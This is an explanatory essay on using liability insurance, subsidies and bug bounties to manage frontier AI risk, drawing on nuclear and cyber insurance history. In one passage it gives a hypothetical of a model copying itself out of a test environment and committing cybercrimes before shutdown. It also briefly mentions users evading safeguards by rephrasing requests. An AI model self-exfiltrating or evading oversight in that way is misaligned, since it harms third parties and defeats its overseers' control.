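# Insurance, subsidies and bug bounties as policy tools for managing AI risk

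## The three instruments and the problem they address

Liability insurance, subsidies and bug bounties are three ways of using money to make a technology safer. Under a liability policy, a company pays an insurer a yearly premium, and the insurer compensates people the company harms, up to an agreed sum. A subsidy is public money, such as a grant, a tax credit or a prize, that covers part of the cost of safety work. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report flaws in a system. Outside AI, American law requires nuclear power operators to insure against harm to the public, American tax credits support research on drugs for rare diseases, and software companies pay people who find security holes. Researchers and legislators now want to apply these tools to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

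The argument for these instruments starts from the claim that a frontier AI developer, left alone, will spend less on safety than society would want. Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, and Shavell (2000), in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, calls a precaution cost-justified if it costs less than the expected harm it removes. Society gains from every cost-justified precaution, but a company has a financial reason to buy only those that save the company itself more than they cost. For at least four reasons, some cost-justified precautions would not save a frontier AI developer more than they cost.

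### Why a developer may spend too little

Much of the harm from an AI accident could fall on people who have no dealings with the developer. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, separates accidents that hurt a product's customers from accidents that hurt third parties. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance, but the company did not fund the research.) A chatbot that invents facts loses customers to one that invents fewer, so developers work on that flaw without any push from government. Trout's example of an accident that hurts third parties is a model that copies itself out of a test environment and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The victims are not customers, so lost sales do little to make the developer guard against such an accident.

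The traditional remedy is to let victims sue. Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays for it, careful or not. Under negligence, the injurer pays only if it took less than reasonable care. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, compare liability for AI harm to a carbon price, since both make a company pay for costs it would otherwise leave to others. Weil has long advocated AI liability, but their main point about insurance holds whether or not one shares that view. A company that nobody can sue has no reason to insure against lawsuits, and if a law forced it to buy a policy anyway, the premiums would bear no relation to the danger. Insurance brings the threat of liability forward in time but cannot replace liability.

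Liability deters a company less when it is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay in full for the harm it might cause. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility can lose at most its $100 million, so it may build a plant that should not be built and then spend too little on running it safely. Let *x* be spending on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident at that level of care, *h* the harm and *y* the company's assets. The socially optimal *x* minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)*h*. The company instead minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)min(*y*, *h*), so it spends too little on care if *y* is smaller than *h*.

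Whether frontier developers are judgment-proof is open to dispute. Trout compared the main developers' finances as of 2025 with a liability of $20 billion, which he takes to be about the most that private insurers will cover for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and could pay. Several startups probably could not, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's ability to pay would have depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. Trout concluded, contrary to his earlier writing, that judgment-proofness is not the main distortion in the industry. But that conclusion depends on the size of the harm, since a trillion-dollar judgment would have exceeded the net assets of every company on his list.

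Trout puts more weight on spillovers, the benefits of research that go to others, including competitors, rather than to whoever paid for it. Safety research consists largely of ideas, which are hard to keep in house, and its cost comes before any return. A developer that worked out how to catch a model deceiving its users would pay the full cost, and its rivals would benefit too. Spillovers can also reach a developer's customers. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it for a customer chatbot. Safety training by the supplier helps every agency, but the supplier recovers only part of that value in fees, so it may do less training than would be best for the market as a whole. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes. Subsidies are the usual answer to spillovers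 because they lower the price of work whose benefits the buyer cannot keep.

The fourth reason is that AI models have many flaws nobody has found, and a company cannot fix a flaw it doesn't know about. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers still cannot fully prevent their models from explaining how to commit crimes, and users sometimes get past the safeguards just by rephrasing a request or breaking it into steps. Governments know even less because they have only limited information about how developers test their systems. Bug bounties uncover some of these unknown flaws, and the company pays only for those it accepts as real.

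Competition widens the gap. The Stanford economist Charles Jones describes a prisoner's dilemma in which each company reasons that slowing down alone would change nothing and that it is probably safer than its rivals, so it should stay in the race. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much society should spend. American regulators value a statistical life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual GDP per person. In most of the cases Jones considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk is justified, which for the United States is over $310 billion. The inputs are guesses, and the results vary widely. Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, reports that the best level of spending averaged a little over 8% of GDP across 10 million simulations, but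 was zero in about a third of them because the risk was negligible or the spending did no good.

### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how the instruments change a company's calculations. It has the same structure as one in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005), with larger numbers. A firm has $10 billion in assets and a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, for which it is strictly liable. Expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the firm can lose no more than it owns, so its own expected loss is $10 million a year (0.1% of $10 billion).

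Its engineers propose a measure that costs $40 million a year and halves the chance of the accident. Society would save $500 million a year in expected harm, over twelve times the cost. The firm would save only $5 million a year, so it turns the measure down. A negligence rule would strengthen the firm's incentive only a little. If courts counted the measure as reasonable care, adopting it would save the firm its whole $10 million expected payment, which is still far less than $40 million.

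Suppose a law then requires the firm to carry $100 billion of liability cover, and insurers sell it for a premium equal to the payout they expect. The premium is 0.1% of $100 billion, or $100 million a year. The measure would cut the premium to $50 million, so the firm buys the measure.

| Who bears the cost | Expected yearly cost without the measure | With the measure | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
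| Society as a whole | $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| The firm, uninsured | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| The firm, through the premium on $100 billion of cover | $100 million | $50 million | $50 million |

The firm also keeps its original $5 million saving, because a $1 trillion claim would use up the insurance cover and then the firm's assets.

The law has to compel this firm to buy the insurance, because an accident would ruin the firm with or without the policy, and the whole $100 million premium goes to protect other people. Shavell made the same point in 1986 about someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. Seven-tenths of his premium for full cover would pay for losses he would not otherwise bear.

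A subsidy can get the firm to buy the same safety measure without insurance. The firm will pay up to $5 million for the measure, so the state must pay the other $35 million, or 87.5% of the cost. That is still a bargain for the public, but after an accident the subsidised firm can pay its victims $10 billion, 1% of their loss, while the insured firm can pay about $110 billion. Unlike a subsidy for a safety measure, insurance also makes the firm bear more of the risk of operating at all, which may persuade it to give up an activity that is not worth the risk.

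Whether compulsory insurance is enough depends heavily on the amount of cover. At $20 billion, the most Trout thinks private insurers can supply, the measure would cut the premium by only $10 million. Adding the firm's own $5 million makes $15 million, and the firm would again decline unless a subsidy paid the remaining 62.5% of the cost. On these numbers, compulsory insurance is enough by itself only if cover is at least about $70 billion, several times Trout's ceiling.

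Both remedies depend on the insurer or the state being able to verify that the firm has adopted the measure and that it works. If the insurer cannot verify this, the premium stays at $100 million whether or not the firm adopts the measure, and the firm's reward for care falls back to about $5 million. If the state cannot verify it, it may pay for a measure that the firm reports but never puts into practice.

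The example also assumes that the firm knows its risk and has a remedy available. Bounties matter before that point, when flaws are still being found, but the same arithmetic limits them. If an outsider reported the flaw behind half of the risk, and the repair were free, the report would be worth $500 million a year to society. It would be worth $5 million a year to the uninsured firm and about $55 million to the firm with $100 billion of cover, and neither would sensibly offer a bounty larger than its own gain.

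### What can go wrong with cover, and what insurers do about it

Insurance can also create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care because someone else will bear the loss. If the accident in the example would cost $50 billion instead of $1 trillion, the firm would still save $5 million a year by halving the risk without insurance. With $100 billion of cover, its assets are safe, and the firm saves nothing by halving the risk if the insurer cannot observe its precautions. Compulsory cover would then remove the firm's already weak incentive to take care.

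Shavell (2005) adds a second, smaller effect: paying the premium leaves the firm with less of its own money to lose. He concludes that when insurers cannot observe how much care a firm takes, requiring companies to hold a minimum of assets may work better than compulsory insurance. Requiring full cover can also shut out companies that ought to operate. In the example, a $1 trillion policy would cost $1 billion a year, a tenth of everything the firm owns, and a firm whose work was worth more than the harm it risked might be unable to find the money. The best requirement may therefore be well below the full harm.

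Adverse selection, a separate problem, arises when the riskiest customers are the keenest to buy and the insurer cannot tell them apart from the rest. If one developer has a 0.1% chance of a disaster and another 0.3%, the insurer must charge both for 0.2%. The safer company then pays double its fair price and has reason to leave, and if it does, the insurer must charge the remaining company more. Compulsory insurance stops the safer company from leaving, but the insurer still cannot tell the two apart, so the safer company gets no discount for its care. Trout cites research on consumers that sometimes finds the reverse, with anxious people buying cover and overconfident ones going without. It is unclear whether companies behave that way.

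Insurers use the contract to limit their losses. A deductible leaves the first part of every loss with the customer, a policy limit caps what the insurer will pay, and an exclusion removes a kind of loss from cover. Most policies exclude war, for example. Insurers call it silent cover when a policy neither names nor excludes a risk, and disputes about it can end up in court. Insurers can also inspect a customer's premises, require particular precautions, or refuse to pay a claim if the customer lied on the application.

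Some of these defences may do more than contain moral hazard. Regulation by insurance is the idea that insurers reduce harm through the prices, conditions and inspections they impose on customers. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the case for it in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), and the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, published a shorter version. They argue that insurers know more than most customers about which precautions work, and that competition pushes insurers to use this knowledge because safer customers are cheaper to cover. Car insurers often take 20% off the premium for an anti-theft transmitter, and they jointly fund an institute that crash-tests cars. The institute also addresses the spillover problem, since an industry body can pay for research that no single driver would. Trout adds that insurers can improve on what companies would do uninsured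 only where something, such as judgment-proofness or overconfidence, was already keeping care too low. Even there, insurers' efforts must outweigh the moral hazard their own policies create, and how often they do is disputed.

### From insurer to reinsurer

An insurer that sold a $100 billion policy could not safely keep the whole risk. It would bear the first part of any loss and buy cover for the rest from reinsurers, which are companies that insure insurers. The reinsurer takes a share of the premium and pays a share of the claim, and it can pass part of that risk on to others. Victims still claim against the original policy. If reinsurers refuse a risk, the insurer may have to exclude it too.

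Reinsurance works well for independent losses, such as house fires. It is less suited to correlated losses, in which many policyholders suffer at once from the same cause, because the claims all reach the same few reinsurers together. A flaw in one widely used AI model could cause such losses. European rules require insurers and reinsurers to hold enough capital to survive a year of foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence, and Trout expects this to make them study rare disasters more closely than their customers do. But their capital is limited. He puts the combined surplus of American property and casualty insurers at around $1.1 trillion, barely more than the cost of the single accident in the example. For losses beyond the private market's limit, the remaining option is a backstop, which is a promise, usually from a government, to pay what private insurance does not cover. The United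 States has provided backstops for terrorism, by reinsuring insurers, and for nuclear power.

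## Nuclear liability insurance and government backstops

In the mid-1950s American utilities hesitated to build nuclear plants because a single accident might bring claims larger than the company's worth. Insurers were also hesitant, but in 1956 they pooled their funds and offered $60 million of liability cover, at least four times what they had ever offered any other American industry. A bad accident could cost far more than that. Congress filled part of the gap with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators to carry the private cover, promised up to $500 million of federal money on top, and capped total liability at the combined $560 million.

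The law was meant from the start to guarantee money for victims and to remove a deterrent to private investment, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress written for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. Much of the report's material on insurance came from American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the policies, so it reflects the insurers' view.

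In 1975 Congress required operators of large reactors to fund a second layer of cover among themselves, and the government's share shrank as that layer grew. The federal guarantee for large reactors effectively ended in November 1982, when the 80th large reactor got its licence and private cover passed $560 million. Congress has extended the Price-Anderson Act five times. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021) explains that, before the latest extension, the NRC asked for ten more years instead of the usual twenty, mainly because new reactor designs were on the way. In 2024 Congress extended the Act by forty years, so the scheme can take in new reactors until the end of 2065.

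### How the layers work

A US nuclear operator's liability policy insures everyone who contributed to an accident except the federal government, so it pays even if a part from an outside supplier caused the release. Under this arrangement, which lawyers call channelling, victims claim in one place and one federal court hears their cases. After a severe release the operator must give up most of its legal defences, so victims need only prove that radiation from the plant harmed them, which amounts to strict liability. Ordinary property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents, which avoids disputes over whether they implicitly cover them.

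Channelling also helps insurers. If every supplier bought its own policy, one accident could trigger several policies, and insurers would offer less coverage on each.

The money comes in layers. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (July 2025) gives the current amounts.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Site policy | American Nuclear Insurers, out of yearly premiums | $500 million per site |
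| Shared layer | Every operator of a large reactor, after the accident | Up to about $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion from 95 reactors |
| Surcharge on the shared layer | The same operators, if the money runs short | Up to about $7.9 million more per reactor |
| Above about $16.3 billion | Nobody automatically; Congress decides | No set amount |

Operators put almost nothing into the shared layer in a normal year. After an accident that exhausts the site policy, each operator owes the same amount per reactor, wherever the accident happened. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), no operator has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any one year. Collecting the full amount would therefore take more than six years, so victims of a very large accident might have to wait for some of their money. Once payouts pass 15% of the funds,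 a federal court must approve a plan for who gets paid first.

Reactors under 100 megawatts still have the federal backstop that large reactors outgrew in 1982, under an older rule that resembles the 1957 arrangement. Their private cover can be as low as $4.5 million and never exceeds $74 million, and the government pays the rest, up to a total of $560 million. NuScale, one of the developers now hoping to sell small reactors, has designed a plant of up to six 77-megawatt reactors. The whole plant would need one private policy of at most $74 million, backed by at least $486 million of federal money.

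Most countries with nuclear power have much less private money available than the United States. According to Arceneaux and colleagues, the American scheme could draw on $13.4 billion from non-government sources in 2020, while France had $0.8 billion for its 56 reactors and Japan had $1.1 billion for its 33. European treaties rely more on public money. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) lists at least €700 million of private cover under the Paris Convention, then at least €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states together.

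### Three Mile Island and the untested layer

The largest payout came after March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Private insurers had $140 million of cover available. By the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave, adjusters were ready to advance living expenses to evacuees. They asked people to return any unspent money, and some did, returning several thousand dollars in all. The insurers reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages and later settled a class action over economic losses. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. The payout totaled about $71 million, with $42 million for compensation and $29 million for handling and fighting claims.

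No American nuclear accident has cost the public more than the site policy would cover, so nobody has drawn on the shared layer. Between 1957 and 2018 insurers received claims over 243 alleged incidents and paid out about $522 million, including for Three Mile Island. Most of the claims came from workers or neighbours who blamed routine operations. The scheme has paid small and medium-sized claims promptly, but that record cannot show whether the owners of the ninety-odd reactors would all pay $166 million per reactor after a disaster at someone else's plant.

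The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, according to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, and Arceneaux and colleagues put the total damage above $200 billion. Three reactors released radiation, so the research service calculates that the same accident in the United States would trigger the shared layer three times and provide up to $47.8 billion. Congress would have to decide what to do about the remaining damage.

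### What the cap is worth to operators

Critics call the liability cap a subsidy because operators pay nothing for harm above it. Supporters answer that victims get an assured source of compensation, probably sooner than through ordinary lawsuits, at little cost to the taxpayer. Both can be right, in which case the disagreement is about the size of the subsidy.

The size of the subsidy from the liability cap depends on how often very large accidents happen, and there have been too few to know the rate. If a $100 billion accident happens once in 100,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), the $84 billion above the cap averages out to about $840,000 a year for each reactor. The figure is $8.4 million if the accident happens once in 10,000 reactor-years, and $84,000 if it happens once in a million.

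Published estimates of the subsidy vary almost as widely. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million a year per reactor in 1990. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected the calculation in 1998 and got about $2.3 million, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008. A site with one reactor pays an average premium of about $1.1 million a year for its $500 million policy, so the subsidy may be worth anywhere from about half the premium to about 20 times the premium. None of these estimates is firm enough to settle whether the cap is a good deal for the public.

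Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that the cap need not make operators careless, though this is disputed. If the cap is well above a judgment-proof company's assets and the company must insure up to it, the company still has more reason to take care than under liability alone. He adds that beyond some very large sum, extra liability would probably lead companies to do less of the activity rather than take more care.

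That argument applies better to a company with its own policy than to the nuclear scheme. After a $16 billion accident, the operator at fault owes the shared layer the same amount per reactor as an operator with a perfect safety record. If it owns one reactor, it pays about 1% of the bill. Raising the cap by charging every reactor more would not change that share. Sharing losses probably weakens an operator's incentive to prevent accidents more than the cap does.

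An operator can still lose a great deal on its own site. The cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly fourteen times what the insurers spent on the public's claims. The NRC responded by requiring at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at every site, so that an operator can afford to stabilise and decontaminate a wrecked reactor. This insurance reduces the operator's loss, but it does not restore the plant or its licence.

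Contractors at the Energy Department's own nuclear sites pay even less for their accidents, because the department indemnifies them for their entire liability. The Department of Energy (2023) told Congress that the indemnity supports safety, though it has an interest in saying so. The law also lets the department fine contractors for safety violations, and employees who knowingly and wilfully break nuclear safety rules can face prosecution.

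### What the insurers' engineers do

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) is the only seller of the site policy. It is an association of insurance companies (23 in 2019) that split every premium and loss in agreed shares. Its members kept 31% of the risk in 1998 and passed the rest to reinsurers. By 2019 they kept 66%, which Trout takes as a sign that insurers have grown more confident in their judgement of the risk. But the policy's limit has not kept up with inflation. It was $60 million in 1957, worth $546 million in 2019 money, and $450 million in 2019.

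Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but serious nuclear accidents are too rare for that, so ANI relies on its underwriters' judgement. They consider the reactor's type, use, size, location, containment and operating history. Size and location usually affect the price most, and an operator cannot change either by taking more care.

American Nuclear Insurers (ANI) bases premiums partly on the work of its engineers, who visit plants, collect information for the underwriters and recommend ways to make accidents less likely or less harmful. The visits produce an Engineering Rating Factor for each site, which can add a surcharge to the premium. ANI says in *Engineering for Safety* that its inspections supplement those of the NRC and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own inspection body, and that it keeps in touch with both to avoid duplicating work. According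 to Trout, the rating factor correlates with the NRC's reports and with a safety index that INPO mostly keeps private. This suggests that the engineers can tell well-run plants from badly run ones, though they may mostly be finding what the other two inspectors have already found.

A surcharge that doubled the premium of a single-reactor site would cost the operator only about $1.1 million a year, and the operator would get some of that back. ANI puts roughly three-quarters of each premium into a reserve, holds it for ten years and refunds what claims have not used up. In 2018 it returned $53 million, or 92% of the reserve premiums from 2008. The refund depends on claims across the whole industry, so a careful operator does not get a larger one for its own record. An operator considering a precaution that costs tens of millions of dollars would not base the decision on its liability premium.

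There is some evidence that insurers judged the aggregate risk well. Trout cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in 400 reactor-years. A 1975 government study had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events found that the government's estimate was too low and the insurers' was closer to the truth. This comparison makes the insurers look a little better than they were, because the 1981 study came two years after Three Mile Island, and premiums also include expenses, profit and an allowance for uncertainty.

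### Who made the plants safer

American nuclear plants run more safely and reliably than they did decades ago, and utilities, the NRC, INPO and insurers can all claim some credit. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, from NEI, the industry's trade association, lists the utilities' own safety culture, the NRC and INPO among the causes, but not insurers. A trade association would naturally rather credit its members than their insurers, but it is plausible that insurers mattered less than the other three.

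The NRC has the clearest power over nuclear plants, because they cannot run without an NRC licence. It ordered changes after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and again after Fukushima, without having to wait for insurance policies to come up for renewal.

INPO's power comes from the operators, who share both the cost of one another's accidents and the public reaction to them. A company with ten reactors could owe nearly $1.7 billion for an accident at another company's plant, so it has a strong reason to want other operators inspected. Trout describes a utility that ignored INPO's warnings until INPO took the unusual step of sending them to the company's board and the NRC. The chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs. INPO could not have fired them itself and relied on the authority of the board and the regulator.

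Insurance does help sustain this arrangement. The operators own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which sells the property cover that the NRC requires and insists that its members belong to INPO. In slides for a 2020 workshop, NEIL (2020) stated the principle that each insured plant should present roughly the same risk. Its staff pursue this through site visits and a common loss-control manual, rather than by charging risky plants more. This makes sense for a mutual, because the other owners bear a weak member's losses.

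The insurers' own contribution to safety is hard to measure because there are no uninsured large plants to compare. All of them have had ANI's cover, NRC oversight and, since soon after Three Mile Island, INPO's inspections. *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (Gudgel, 2022), a dissertation that supplied much of Trout's evidence on ANI, used case studies of nuclear power, pollution and hospital cybersecurity. It concluded that insurance "can improve the safety posture" of firms in new technologies, which is a claim only about what is possible. In nuclear power, the regulator and the industry's inspectors probably contributed most to safety, while the insurers added further scrutiny and, through NEIL, a membership requirement.

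### Terrorism insurance in the United States and Britain

Before September 11, 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in standard commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, more than any previous event had cost insurers. They and their reinsurers then excluded terrorism or raised its price steeply. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the premium per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold.

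Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which reinsures insurers instead of setting up a pool. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to business customers, who may turn it down. Under the 2019 renewal, which runs to the end of 2027, the government pays only if the Treasury certifies an attack and insured losses pass $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the lines the Act covers. The government then pays 80% of the remainder, and the total for a year cannot exceed $100 billion. An insurer with $1 billion of premiums and $700 million of losses would pay $300 million and the government $400 million. Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection, but the Treasury can later recover money through a surcharge on commercial policyholders in general.

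Britain had met the same problem a decade earlier, after IRA bombs in London drove reinsurers out of the market. In 1993 the insurers and the government set up Pool Re, a mutual reinsurer owned by the insurers that use it. Members pay premiums to pass their terrorism risk to Pool Re, and the premiums build up a fund. If the fund runs out, the Treasury lends Pool Re whatever it needs, and Pool Re pays the Treasury for this guarantee. Insurers, and through them building owners, therefore pay for the backstop before any attack.

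The American design creates moral hazard in theory. An insurer that gets free reinsurance has less reason to charge for the worst losses, to avoid concentrating coverage in one city, or to ask a landlord about barriers and guards. Orszag (2003), in *Homeland Security and the Private Sector*, told the commission investigating the September 11 attacks that companies have some incentive to protect their property against terrorists but not enough. Premiums that fell when security improved could strengthen that incentive, but free reinsurance makes such premiums less likely.

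ANI's policies show how a backstop changes what insurers will risk. After September 11, ANI replaced its separate terrorism limits for each nuclear site with one limit shared by the whole industry. It restored the separate limits once the 2002 Act was in force, and Arceneaux and colleagues report that it would probably return to the shared limit if the Act lapsed. Insurers clearly take on more terrorism risk when the government carries the extreme losses, but Congress intended this, so it is weak evidence of moral hazard and no evidence on whether anyone guards a building less carefully. Trout finds evidence that insurers charge some industries more than others for terrorism cover, so the backstop has not entirely stopped them from pricing risk. In the scheme's first two decades the Treasury certified no attack and paid no claims, so nobody has yet been able to compare insurers' losses under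 it with the premiums they charged.

### What the nuclear scheme depends on

The nuclear scheme works, as far as anyone has tested it, in an unusual industry with few plants, all in known locations. ANI's engineers can visit every plant, and the operators can monitor one another. But the shared layer needs a fair number of members. Five reactors paying at today's rates would raise about $830 million, while 95 would raise more than $15 billion. Every closure shrinks the fund a little, and the number of reactors fell from 110 in 1996 to 94 in 2020.

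The scheme also has a single regulator, the NRC, that can compel every operator to take part. It checks that each operator has its cover as part of licensing the plant, and it adjusts the shared layer for inflation every five years. Because no operator can opt out, the scheme avoids adverse selection. Under the terrorism scheme, by contrast, a landlord who thinks an attack unlikely can decline the cover.

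Finally, nuclear accidents are easy to recognise. Instruments detect a serious release of radiation, the plant and its owner are known, and the law defines which events require the operator to waive its defences. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, which considers nuclear liability as a model for AI, predicts disputes over what would count as an insurable AI incident. Nuclear insurers face similar disputes when harm develops slowly. Radiation can cause illness decades after exposure, and some claims of the past ten or fifteen years concern doses that people say they received in the 1960s. In those cases the insurer knows which plant it covered, but the parties still dispute whether the plant made anyone ill.

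## Cyber insurance and its effect on security

Nuclear insurers cover fewer than a hundred large American reactors and can send an engineer to each one. Cyber insurers, which cover losses from hacking, data theft and computer failure, had about 4.4 million policies in force in the United States in 2024, and the attackers their customers face change methods from year to year. Officials still hoped that companies would tighten their security to get cheaper cover, an effect known as regulation by insurance. In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in Washington to work out how to help the cyber insurance market grow. The market did grow, but its effect on security is disputed.

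### From hacker policies to a separate product

Companies first tried to claim for computer losses under ordinary business policies, which insurers had written with fires and floods in mind. Those policies covered "physical" damage or "tangible" property, and judges disagreed about whether data qualified. A Florida court ruled in 1997 that the electronic serial numbers of mobile phones were not tangible property, but an Arizona court held in 2000 that the loss of programming from a computer's memory was physical damage. According to *The Evolution of Cyberinsurance* by Majuca, Yurcik and Kesan, insurers responded to these lawsuits by writing tighter exclusions into general policies and selling cover for computer losses separately.

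Technology companies and insurers launched the earliest hacker insurance policies together in 1998. The International Computer Security Association offered what amounted to a warranty on its own services, worth at most $20,000 per incident and $250,000 a year. Cigna and Cisco offered $10 million, but only to customers who also bought a security assessment and monitoring. Almost all the early policies covered the customer's own losses but not harm to others. AIG added liability cover in 2000, with a limit of $25 million.

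Lawsuits over stolen personal data then created much more demand for cyber insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, trace this to a 2002 California law that made companies tell people about breaches of their personal information, which gave those people a reason to sue. In a 2015 survey, the average breached company spent $1.07 million on legal costs and $170,000 on notifying people. Insurers sold policies to cover those costs, and later extended them to ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

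Worldwide cyber insurance premiums passed $16 billion in 2025, according to a Munich Re estimate reported in Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026). The *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) by the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators, puts American premiums at $9.14 billion in 2024, 7% less than in 2023 and the first fall on record. Premiums written by insurers based in the United States rose from $7.1 billion in 2024 to $7.5 billion in 2025, but Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026) attributes most of that increase to one insurer moving policies from an offshore company to an American one.

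### Merck, NotPetya and silent cover

Even with a separate market for cyber insurance, it remained unclear which cyber losses older kinds of policies covered. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, destroying data while disguised as ransomware. It infected more than 40,000 computers at the drug company Merck, which put its losses at about $1.4 billion. Merck claimed under property policies with a combined limit of $1.75 billion. The policies covered all risks they did not exclude, but they excluded losses from "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, and Merck's insurers refused to pay.

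A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in December 2021. He read the exclusion as referring to conventional warfare and noted that the insurers had kept the old wording even though they knew states carried out cyberattacks. An appeals court agreed in May 2023. By then some insurers had settled, and about $700 million of cover remained in dispute. The others settled in January 2024, six and a half years after the attack and shortly before the state's Supreme Court was due to hear the case.

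The delay was costly for Merck. Silent cover also weakens the case for insurance as a form of regulation, because an insurer that does not realise it is covering cyberattacks has no reason to charge for that risk or ask about the customer's network.

In July 2019, Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where groups of investors called syndicates insure large and unusual risks, ordered its syndicates to end silent cover by stating in every policy whether cyber losses were covered or excluded. The order applied to property policies from January 2020 and to other kinds in stages until mid-2021. Syndicates could comply by excluding cyber losses, but customers could then see the gap and buy a separate policy, and the sellers of that policy knew what they were insuring.

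In 2022 Lloyd's told syndicates that, from the end of March 2023, their stand-alone cyber policies must exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks and set out how insurer and customer would decide whether a state was responsible. With such wording, Merck's insurers would not have had to argue over what "warlike" means, but they would still have had to argue over who carried out the attack, which governments often take months to establish.

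Insurers exclude such attacks because they could cause correlated losses. Companies everywhere depend on the same few operating systems and cloud providers, so an insurer cannot spread the risk by selling in different countries or industries. Reinsurance offers limited relief. According to the NAIC, insurers passed on roughly 50% to 65% of global cyber premiums to reinsurers in 2022, but five reinsurers hold about 62% of that market.

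### How insurers judged their customers

An insurer considering a new customer usually sends a long questionnaire. It asks whether the company encrypts its data, installs security updates promptly, has a plan for responding to an attack and uses multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Outside scans look for unpatched servers, outdated software and open ports, where a computer accepts connections. Unlike the questionnaire, a scan does not depend on the customer's honesty, but it reaches only the machines that face the internet.

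Ransomware exposed how little insurers had learned from these checks, as they did not foresee the jump in claims in 2019 and 2020. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, report that insurers doubled or tripled premiums for many customers. The regulators' figures fit that account. The average premium per policy at US-based insurers rose from about $690 in 2020 to $1,860 in 2022, though this average mixes small add-ons with very large policies. The number of policies fell by 7% in 2021 as prices rose.

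Insurers also tightened their checks, and many now require controls such as multi-factor authentication, encryption and firewalls. Some of this was guesswork. One underwriter told researchers that the company's approach to ransomware, rebuilt after the losses of 2020, came "from my understanding and not from real data."

### Prices, checks and the controls insurers demand

Schwarcz, a law professor, and Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, argue that cyber insurance has helped companies cover the cost of attacks but done little to prevent them. They see this as a warning about AI, which they would rather regulate directly than rely on liability and insurance to manage.

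Critics of cyber insurance mainly complain that most insurers set premiums by a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improves its security may not pay less. Insurers could investigate security more thoroughly, but brokers and customers press them to keep checks light, and an insurer that asks for more may lose the customer to a competitor.

Recent prices give some support to the claim about competition. Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026) reports that the rating agency AM Best counted eight consecutive quarters of price cuts up to early 2026. Meanwhile the loss ratio, the share of premiums spent on claims, rose to 53% in 2025, its highest level since the ransomware surge. An AM Best analyst quoted by Reinsurance News said that insurers raised prices immediately after the earlier surge, but this time were cutting them faster as losses grew.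 Most insurers still make a profit at that loss ratio, so they may just be giving up some of their margin. But when prices fall while claims rise, customers can't learn much about their own risk from the price.

Pricing by revenue makes some sense because large companies present more targets. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that revenue predicted the likelihood of a claim better than any other factor it examined. Another study, of companies that host websites, found that size explained 71% of the differences in abuse of their networks, and that adding dozens of security measures explained only another 3%. An insurer can therefore stay solvent with a crude formula. But a company cannot shrink its revenue to become safer, so even an accurate price may give it no incentive to improve its security.

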